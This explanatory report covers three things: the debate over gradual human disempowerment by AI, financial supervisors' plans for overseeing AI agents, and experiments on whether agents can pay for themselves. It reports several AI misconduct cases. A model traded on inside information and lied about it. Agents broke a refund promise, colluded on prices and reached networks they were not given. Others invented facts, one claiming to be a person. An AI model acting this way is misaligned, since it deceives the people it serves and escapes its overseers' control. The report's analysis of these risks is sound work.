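Davidson objects more broadly that every convincing version of the story either requires misaligned AI (systems that don't pursue what people want) or leaves some group of people in power. He guesses that all humans losing power after the technical problem of alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He argues that the heads of a few states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He also thinks that delegating to a competent, well-aligned system could give people more control over what happens to them.

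Kulveit responds by asking whom the system is aligned to. In the pension fund example, the AI works for the fund. It may serve the fund's returns perfectly while voting to close the factory where one of the savers works, even though that saver would gladly accept a smaller pension to keep the job. Kulveit expects most institutions to have AI that is aligned to the institution rather than to the people nominally in charge of it. Davidson asked why those people wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals. Mowshowitz argues that competition explains it, because people at every level who insist on staying involved in decisions lose to those who don't.

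A co-author also suggested that the safest systems may perform worse, so firms might know how to build trustworthy AI but still use something else. Davidson counts that as misalignment, so part of this dispute is about what the word means. He accepts that competitive pressure to hand decisions to misaligned AI is a real danger. They still disagree about whether that pressure would be stronger than the owners' interest in staying in charge, and neither side offers a measurement of it.

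Davidson also wrote the strongest version of the argument he could. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, customers prefer systems that flatter them, and people treat warnings as attacks on their side. Owners keep using AI that gives them a little of what they want and diverts the rest to its own ends. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely on such a scale.

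### Customers and competitors

As long as people have the money, firms should have to sell them what they want. Davidson applies this to culture as well as the economy. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people will choose among it. Kulveit replies that culture also shapes what people choose. Anonymous social media accounts, often run by people with almost no money, already influence what some of the world's richest people think. Davidson points out that people will own the AI that produces the culture. That may not help much because, as a co-author answered, people already produce clickbait for money, and a clickbait company's shareholders would want its AI to make more.

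One objection is that competition should punish a company that serves nobody. Cowen goes further and expects competition among AI systems with many human owners to provide "checks and balances forever", because he sees no reason to think Chinese and American systems would collude against people. Mowshowitz answers that the argument about losing control doesn't involve collusion. Competition drives the handover to AI, and it rewards companies for serving whoever pays. In Critch and Russell's "production web", the automated companies deal mainly with one another and no longer have a reason to look after human customers.

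Somebody still receives the profits, however, and Davidson argues that if people have all the disposable income, the economy will build computer chips only to the extent that they help produce things people want. A co-author replied that a large AI-run organisation's own consumption could become hard to distinguish from investment. For example, the pension fund's companies might put all their profits into each other's data centres every year, promising higher returns later. Savers would see their balances rise while less and less of what the economy produced was for them. Davidson called this an interesting and distinctive way for the economy to tilt towards AI. Shareholders could stop this by demanding dividends, provided they could still tell good investments from those whose returns would always be postponed.

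### How the losses would reinforce each other

If markets stop serving people, the state could tax AI and share out the money. Davidson suggests taxing AI earnings at over 50%. He also suggests a way to avoid permanent dependence on the state. The state would give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem elsewhere, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens, who would depend more on its payments. They compare this with oil-funded states, which can be less attentive to their citizens. In the exchange with Davidson, one co-author said that someone with a job can survive the theft of their savings, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many people on a basic income would feel forced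 to become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead.

Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the argument, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. He puts more weight on people's ability to refuse to work or to rebel. That ability would shrink too if AI took over police work, military units and administration. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out an order they think is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues regard this discretion as one of the limits on even authoritarian governments.

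When people lose control in one area, such as the economy, it becomes harder to use another, such as politics, to regain it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby against limits on AI and pay for campaigns that make delegation seem normal. Voters who rely on AI for news, advice and companionship may be less inclined to support limits, and weaker limits let the companies grow further. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

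Davidson asked why the same connections wouldn't keep the three systems working in people's favor, since they start out that way. A co-author answered that the connections could push in either direction, but thought they could easily work against people, most worryingly if the belief spread that society should hand over power to AI as fast as possible. The argument therefore depends on its claim about cheap substitutes, because the connections can amplify a loss of human influence but something else has to start it.

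### Resistance

Governments could also forbid some kinds of delegation. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, but expect these mostly to delay the loss of control. The more a rule cuts profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind those that don't. Mowshowitz adds that a person can act as a front for an AI. A human supervisor might also approve everything, knowing that anyone who slows the system down will be replaced. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

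Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that proponents of this case consider only feedback that speeds the process up. Societies also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and fight over it. Beliefs can change the outcome too, as when a rumour of bankruptcy brings down a healthy bank. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI and thinks its course could reverse or change suddenly.

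Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and explain why each would lose force. But strikes lose their force only after employers can do without the strikers. If people organised while their work still mattered, they would have much more leverage than the argument implies. So the outcome depends partly on whether people become alarmed before or after they become replaceable, and if wages rise at first, they may become alarmed late.

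### How soon it could happen

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no date of its own. "Gradual" means that the process needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities, but it could still be fast. Mowshowitz mentions an estimate of 5 to 10 years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Millidge expects a transition of many decades or even centuries, with most people living better than they do now. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. These figures are personal judgements about different outcomes, which range from people having a smaller share of the economy to human extinction.

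Davidson finds the slower pace reassuring because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them deal with it, so he thinks most of the work can wait. Waiting is reasonable only if people can recognise the problem while they can still act, and Kulveit and colleagues say the tipping points are unknown. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI spends without supervision. In the pension fund, the trustees could record how often they overrule the system and how much each decision to overrule it costs the savers. If that cost stayed low even as the system took on more of the work, that would count against the argument that control would slip away.

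## The case that financial institutions will keep people in charge

Long before AI agents existed, legislators decided who must answer when a bank loses control of what it does. Banks and insurers need a licence, supervisors can inspect them, and the people who run them can lose their careers over a failure. Supervisors believe that these rules, with some additions for AI, can contain the risks from agents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also optimistic about human control, but they argue that this is because organisations adopt powerful technology slowly and decide for themselves how much power to give it. Their argument depends mainly on how organisations behave, while the supervisors' depends on law, so either could fail even if the other holds.

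### The Bank of England's changing judgement

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, such as many well-run banks selling the same bonds at once. In April 2025 the Committee set out its position on AI in *Financial Stability in Focus* and chose four things to watch: AI in core decisions such as lending, AI in trading, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and cyberattacks.

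Agents were not widespread then, and the Committee saw no sign that firms were widely using autonomous trading models. But it thought that a shift from AI that assists people to AI that acts on its own could add significant risks. A trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, or collude with other models without its human manager intending or noticing. The Committee proposed no new rules. It expected existing rules on models, data and conduct to help limit the risks inside each firm, and planned to monitor the wider system through surveys, talks with traders and supervisors' contacts with firms.

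The House of Commons Treasury Committee called this approach "wait and see". In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected that description and pointed to principles on model risk from 2023 and to AI being one of supervisors' priorities for 2026. Her letter also reported the Financial Policy Committee's judgement in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk", but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more of these kinds of AI. The Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

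Breeden conceded more within three months, saying at the end of June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). She added that relying on a person to oversee every action was unlikely to be realistic, and signalled for the first time that AI might need its own rules. The supervisors' case, which had rested largely on existing rules, now also depends on their adding new ones in time.

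The Bank of England warned in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that rapid advances in AI had raised the risks from cyberattacks and operational failures. In the November edition (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wrote that AI agents had become more sophisticated and that recent incidents showed how hard they are to control, both singly and in groups. Yet according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

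These judgements are compatible because the incidents show what agents can do, while "limited" describes how much financial firms have let them do. The good record so far comes from this limited use, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards would hold if firms handed over more.

### How a person comes to answer for software

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes a named individual responsible for each main area of a firm's business. Regulators must approve that person, and a written statement sets out the person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

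Regulators have already used the regime to penalise a manager over a computer failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many customers could not get at their money. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the supplier was ready.

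Managers responsible for an AI agent are in much the same position. They cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software, so they have a personal reason to refuse an agent that nobody in the firm can explain. But it is unclear what counts as reasonable steps when a system plans its own actions. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers it unresolved who is accountable and liable, and how compensation should work, when automated transactions go wrong.

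The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes 12 practices that firms might adopt. A firm's board of directors sets the boundaries, which may include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. Staff then give each AI agent its own identifier, the fewest permissions it needs, and a list of actions that it may not take or that require approval. After launch, people who did not build the agent should monitor it.

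The FSB suggests extra controls for agents that move money. Suppose a bank sets a threshold of £500,000 and an agent proposes to send £2 million to a new trading partner. One employee checks the reason for the payment, a second confirms it, and a person then enters it into the payment system, which the agent cannot access directly. The bank records who approved what, so an investigator can check later. Payments below £500,000 might need no approval, and staff would have to rely on monitoring to notice if the agent split a large payment into smaller ones.

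Approval of each action is only one of the forms of oversight that the FSB lists.

| Form | What people do | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps with monitoring | Firms with many AI systems |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when something looks wrong | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
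| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy to allow and set limits | Highly autonomous agents |

Firms may add kill switches and a way for customers to appeal. People see less of a system's individual decisions as it becomes more autonomous, but the FSB holds firms and individuals accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

One of the FSB's case studies suggests why firms move away from having people approve everything. A large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. An AI system now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, which used to take staff one to three days, and underwriters review the draft. If each review takes ten minutes, 4,000 reviews take about 667 hours a month, roughly the work of four people. Ten times as many requests would need about 40 reviewers, unless the insurer shortened the reviews or skipped some.

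The FSB accepts that people cannot monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. It also warns about rubber-stamping, in which staff approve whatever an agent recommends, and tells firms to look for signs of it in their records. A reviewer who approves every proposal may be careless or may have an excellent agent. The firm cannot tell which from the records alone, but it could find out by mixing in a few proposals it knows are wrong.

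The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it now tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent may therefore become able to do much more than it could when a firm approved it.

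Firms do not have to follow these practices. In the draft, the FSB called them a menu and said it did not intend them as an international standard. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, asked in its response that they not be turned into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Skadden, a law firm, still predicts in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that they will influence how supervisors work. Supervisors could give them force without any new law by using them to judge whether a manager took reasonable steps.

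### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to keep a good deal of control even where supervisors are weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human direction. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products, which is slow. Factory owners, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations in those areas need evidence that a system works before they depend on it.

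Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. However capable an AI model is, it has no power over a bank's money until it gets access to an account. They expect organisations to grant such access in steps, after a system has proved reliable in less important work. They think more and more human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think control can come from outside the model. A model cannot distinguish a salesman's request for a marketing email from a fraudster's, so no training can make it safe in every use. Some protection has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters. In finance, training may make an agent unlikely to pay a fraudster, while a spending limit caps the loss if the training fails. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from security and engineering, such as minimal permissions, monitoring and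 fail-safes, many of which the FSB also recommends. If they are right, a bank can control an agent without fully understanding or trusting it.

The pension trustees in the previous section also chose each step, but still ended up with little control over the companies they owned. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo built its lead on a strong safety record while serious accidents damaged less careful rivals. Where customers and investors don't punish companies for controlling AI poorly, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to require good control.

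Some evidence from finance supports this view. The FSB found banks more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions than in back-office work, partly because the systems are hard to explain. Business Quarter reports that only 2% of firms in the British authorities' October 2026 survey said they had deployed agents with broad autonomy. But the FSB also found that adoption appears to have accelerated since 2024. Adoption may also be faster than the comparison with factories suggests, because an agent that can use the same software as a clerk requires less rebuilding than an electric motor did.

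Firms in the early stages of gradual disempowerment would show the same caution, since people would still be checking most decisions. The two accounts' predictions differ only later, when firms start to lose customers because they check decisions closely. Today's low levels of autonomy are therefore consistent with both.

A more immediate problem with the distinction between capability and power is that AI agents can gain access nobody gave them, as the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's networks in July 2026 did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of security outside the model, which better security can fix. But then control depends on defences keeping up with the model's capabilities, as well as on how much power an organisation chooses to give it. The FSB advises several layers of defence for this reason, and warns that advanced AI can sometimes get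 past some of them, including intrusion detection systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their view. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they said that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they set out common ground with the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. Their optimism is thus partly advice about what organisations should refuse to delegate, and it gives no assurance about firms that ignore that advice.

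### Software that finds the gaps first

Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI lets firms find and exploit gaps in the rules faster than human supervisors can respond. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to drive adoption, and they see little that authorities can do to slow it.

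Capital rules show how such a gap works. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that they bear the first losses. In a simplified version of the rule:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A bank must hold £8 million of capital against a £100 million loan with a risk weight of 100%. If it can restructure the loan so that the rules assign it a weight of 50%, it needs only £4 million, even if the real risk has not changed. Bankers have looked for such structures for decades. An AI system could examine thousands of them in the time a lawyer takes to examine one, while supervisors may need years to agree to change the rules.

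Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that AI weakens the incentives that supervision depends on. Supervisors try to make a bank act in society's interest, and the bank must now make its AI do the same. Fines, damaged reputations and lost bonuses influence bankers but not algorithms. They cite an experiment in which a language model, told to comply with securities law, traded on inside information and lied about it. The experiment used an older model in a simulated firm, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would happen with a bank's agents.

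Supervisors can answer that they need only the software's manager, not the software itself, to worry about what it might do. Danielsson and Uthemann reply that after a failure it may be impossible to tell whether the bank, its supplier, an executive or the model's developers were responsible, because the system leaves little evidence of how it reached a decision.

The senior managers regime partly solves this problem by naming the responsible person in advance, but regulators still have to show that this person failed to take reasonable steps. A manager might follow all 12 of the FSB's practices and be blameless when an agent does something nobody foresaw or could stop. People would then have lost control even though the law had worked as intended.

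Supervisors can also write rules about results, as the Prudential Regulation Authority says it already does. Such rules are harder to evade with a clever structure than a formula would be. But the regulator must then argue with each bank over whether the result was acceptable. That takes skilled staff, and Danielsson and Uthemann say the authorities struggle to recruit them.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that supervisors use AI too. Supervisors' systems would connect directly to banks' systems and test how these would respond to a shock or a new rule. Authorities that cannot legally share data could train a common model by exchanging only the model's weights. The Bank of England's work has so far been more modest. In her April letter, Breeden described work on language models that would help supervisors extract data and ask questions about it in ordinary English. Danielsson and Uthemann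 think authorities that engage with AI could supervise markedly better than they do now, and expect more fraud and more crises if authorities don't engage.

### Activity outside the licensed firms

A bank's senior managers answer for the bank, but not for the company that built its AI model or for a customer's own AI agent. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted in 2025 that AI could give financial firms other than banks a larger role in some markets. Breeden says that Bank of England staff meet firms outside its regulatory reach to learn how they use AI. These meetings don't give the Bank of England authority over those firms.

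In 2023, Parliament gave the Treasury a way to bring important suppliers under oversight by designating them "critical third parties". The rules were ready in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of the year. Until that happens, supervisors depend largely on banks to control their own suppliers. If a firm cannot learn enough about a supplier's model, the FSB tells it to test the model more, restrict it to low-risk work or not use it. Following that advice may be difficult if every competitor relies on the same few models.

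Supervisors have some indirect influence over activity outside licensed firms, because much of it still needs a bank. Hedge funds borrow from banks, and a shopping agent usually pays from a bank account. Business Quarter reports that some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, and that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. A bank that cannot establish these facts can refuse to make the payment. Supervisors have less influence where an agent can hold and move money without a bank.

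Even complete coverage would not solve the problem that led the Financial Policy Committee to study AI. Suppose a bank has a million savers with £5,000 each, and a fifth of them use agents that look for the best interest rate. If a competitor raises its rate slightly, £1 billion could leave the bank in a day. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted and no senior manager broke a rule.

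The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are studying the trading version of this problem in Project Logos, which places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers. Breeden wrote that similar work with international partners could explore how to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. This is still research, and supervisors cannot yet require anyone to build such goals into their agents.

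## Can AI agents earn more than they cost to run?

To show that an AI agent pays for itself, someone has to publish what it earned and what it cost over the same period. Most reports give only one figure. Even Qu and colleagues, who expect self-funding agents soon, take their earnings example from one system and their cost example from another.

### A margin of $32 a week

The earnings come from an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week from a platform that pays for content. The costs are those of MiniMax's M2.5, the model that runs for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. A week has 168 hours, so an agent with both figures would have a small surplus:

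$200 − (168 × $1) = $32

Nobody has shown that one agent can have both the blog-writing agent's earnings and M2.5's low running cost. The blog-writing agent may have used a more expensive model, and M2.5 might write posts that earn less. The calculation also leaves out the tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts that Qu and colleagues count as operating costs, as well as any human labour. If a person spent an hour a week sorting out the agent's accounts and charged $32 for it, no profit would be left.

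The agent earned about ten cents a post. A 16% cut in what the platform pays would eliminate the surplus, and so would a ban lasting little more than a day. But the agent may not need to run all week. If it could produce the same posts in 100 hours, it would keep $100. The margin is so thin that whether there is a surplus at all depends on the costs not counted here.

### When a paid job is worth attempting

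A blog can earn a little from every post, but a freelancer usually gets paid only if the client accepts the work. Suppose a job pays a fee F, an attempt costs c, and the client accepts the result with probability p. On average the agent gains only if

p × F > c, which means p > c / F

An agent that spends $5 attempting a job that pays $50 on success needs more than a 10% chance of success to make a profit on average. If a person charges $20 to check the work before delivery, the cost rises to $25 and the threshold to 50%, although the check should also make success more likely. If each rejection also costs the agent an amount L in refunds or lost customers, the condition becomes p > (c + L) / (F + L), where p is the chance of success, c is the cost of an attempt and F is the fee. With L at $50 and no human check, the threshold is 55%.

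An agent that passes the threshold on each job can still lose money, because some costs don't depend on the number of jobs. An agent with a 30% chance at that $50 job gains $10 per attempt on average, if rejections cost it nothing extra. If its server and subscriptions cost $50 a week, it has to find five such jobs every week to break even.

The Remote Labor Index recorded a 2.5% success rate for a leading agent in 2025. At that rate, an agent doing $200 jobs could spend at most $5 on each attempt without losing money on average, and clients would reject 39 of every 40 deliveries. An agent that succeeded 25% of the time could spend up to $50 per attempt.

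An agent with a poor overall score could still make money by taking only the jobs it does well, provided it can identify them in advance. Qu and colleagues note that agents do well at narrower tasks such as writing code, but often fail to deliver complete professional work in 3D modelling or architecture.

### Project Vend

Running a shop is harder to split into single jobs, because the same agent has to find suppliers, set prices and keep enough cash for the next order. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known attempt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it with Andon Labs, a startup that tests how much of a business AI agents can manage. In the first phase, in the spring of 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

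Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and, without the agent knowing, also acted as its wholesaler. The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large number of tungsten cubes, which staff had begun ordering as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and models could fix many of the failures.

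The second phase went better. Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also added a second agent as chief executive and a third to design merchandise. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so nobody can tell how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic lists compulsory procedures among the changes that helped most. For example, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The chief executive agent was less useful, possibly because it used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal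 transcendence", and a self-funding agent would have had to pay for those messages.

The later profits also depended on people and equipment outside the business. Staff delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. An engraving machine that Andon Labs had bought helped make some tungsten cubes profitable. A member of staff stopped the agents from agreeing to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that the United States banned in 1958. Anthropic doesn't subtract the cost of this help, or of running Claude, from the profits.

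The agents' results also depended on their customers. Anthropic says the agents gave fewer discounts partly because its employees had grown tired of asking for them. It also let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had not grown tired of asking, try the system. Futurism reports that the newspaper's agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

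### A simulated year

Before Andon Labs tried running a real vending business, it built a simulated one called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to order stock, negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest, and handle late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

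Scores have risen quickly. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By August, Claude Opus 5 had the best average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 was competing against machines run by two other models, so its result may not be strictly comparable with those of agents that had no competitors. Its balance was about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would make.

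The improvement has not been steady. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the older Opus 4.7. One reason, according to a post collected by Backlist, a daily selection of posts from X, is that Opus 4.8 was easier for hostile agents to exploit. Upgrading a profitable agent to Opus 4.8 could therefore have lost its owner money.

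Some of the profit also came from behaviour that would get a real business into trouble. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. When several agents competed, it agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. A real shop that did these things would face chargebacks and perhaps a fine, so it would earn less than the simulated one.

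The experimenters also set the price an agent pays for the text it writes. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary of the test, says that agents are charged $100 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes) and write 60 to 100 million tokens per run. If those figures are right, an agent pays $6,000 to $10,000 a year for its own output, about as much as the better models have left at the end. Halving the charge would add thousands of dollars to the final balance without making the agent any better at business.

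In a different kind of simulation, agents had to earn the energy they needed to keep running. *AI Agent Economics* ran groups of six agents in simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its AI model, and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle.

In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Their charges came to about 3,840 units (18,349 model calls, plus running costs for 791 days, summed across agents), so their earnings covered about a quarter of what they used. Most of the rest came out of the energy they had started with. The three puzzles offered each day paid 70 units in total, and six agents cost only about 29 units a day to run, but the agents solved too few puzzles to cover that cost.

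Some agents gave or lent energy to others that were about to run out, and in 30 cases the recipient lasted another day. This kept individual agents going but added nothing to the group's income. The experimenters chose the prices and the puzzles, so the figure of a quarter is not an estimate of what agents could earn elsewhere. The experiment does show that agents can trade, lend and help one another while the group is running out of money.

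### A shop that employs people

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells books, candles, games and snacks. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a rent of $7,500 a month on a three-year lease. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed the applicants. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

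Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said three weeks after the opening that Luna was making a profit (Pena, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, 2026). But after about five months, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 and the AI had cost about the same, according to a German trade report (etailment, *KI-Agentin Luna*, 2026). A little over $60,000 of the original money was left.

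Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so rent and AI together cost about $57,500, excluding stock and wages. That is nearly three times the shop's revenue.

These figures also suggest that Luna's budget doesn't cover all of the shop's costs. The shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, so it has spent $60,000. Rent and AI would account for all but $2,500 of that, and $2,500 is far too little for five months of stock, furnishings and staff. Andon Labs probably pays some of these costs from other funds. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) says that the company employs and pays the workers itself.

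Other accounts differ on the details, but none reports that the shop made a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of the AI, whereas etailment describes the two as about equal. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes the shop as "down $62,000" after four months, though that may be the amount left rather than the amount lost.

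People do a good deal of the management too. Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts Andon Labs staff when Luna breaks a rule. Etailment reports that staff have stepped in several times over employment law. One employee told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation" (quoted in Entrepreneur).

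The shop is nevertheless a harsh test of whether agents can support themselves. Its founders wanted to see where an agent fails and didn't expect much profit. They also chose a physical shop, which has to pay rent that an agent selling blog posts or software would avoid. No one ran the same shop with a human manager, who might have lost money too.

Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm to run. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a much more positive account after two weeks. But two busy weeks don't show that the café makes a profit, especially when the novelty of an AI manager may be drawing people in.

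### What still goes wrong

The agents in these experiments have tended to fail in the same few ways, and newer models have reduced some of these failures more than others. In the first phase of Project Vend, for example, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Once it could always see what it had paid, it usually priced its goods above cost.

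Luna has made the opposite mistake, charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Software can compare a price with an invoice, but an invoice doesn't show how much customers are willing to pay. Judging that takes some knowledge of the customers and nearby shops, which Luna's sales suggest it lacks.

Agents have also been too easy to talk into discounts. Claudius gave Anthropic's employees 25% off even though they made up nearly all its customers. It then announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. In the second phase, the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credit.

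Anthropic suspects this comes from training models to be helpful, which makes them behave more like a friend than a shopkeeper. Opus 4.6 no longer had this weakness, but it had become dishonest and did not pay the refund it had promised. Andon Labs' other founder, Lukas Petersson, says more ruthless models have been more profitable in the company's tests. An owner who wants both profit and honest dealing may therefore have to accept less profit or pay to check the agent's conduct.

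AI agents have continued to invent facts. In 2025 Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist, and for a day it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver goods by hand. In 2026 Luna offered to send an employee an advance on her wages through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account. Luna's error was less bizarre and did less harm, but a business can lose a week's margin by sending a single payment to the wrong place.

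Agents still drift over long periods, though the problem has changed. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to rely on notes about what happened earlier. If it doesn't look up the right note, it behaves as if the note didn't exist. Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna wrote an attendance policy when the shop opened and later lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy, and people reviewed the decision before carrying it out.

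A newer model did not solve this. News Anyway reported that in July, while Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded no problem. The best models now get through a simulated year without breaking down, but an agent can work smoothly for months while forgetting its own rules.

### Money made by trading

Trading seems easier for an agent because it needs no shelves, staff or customers, but the return needed to cover its running costs depends on how much money it has to invest. An agent that costs $1 an hour to run needs $8,760 a year. With $10,000 to invest, it would have to make 88% a year to cover that. With $1 million, it would need less than 1%, which it could earn from a savings account. Whoever supplied the $1 million would be the agent's sponsor, and the income would not show that the agent could trade well.

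In contests such as Alpha Arena, AI models trade real money against one another, so their gains and losses are real, unlike those in simulations. But luck can easily decide a short contest. If six agents have no skill and each has an independent 50% chance of making a profit, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%.

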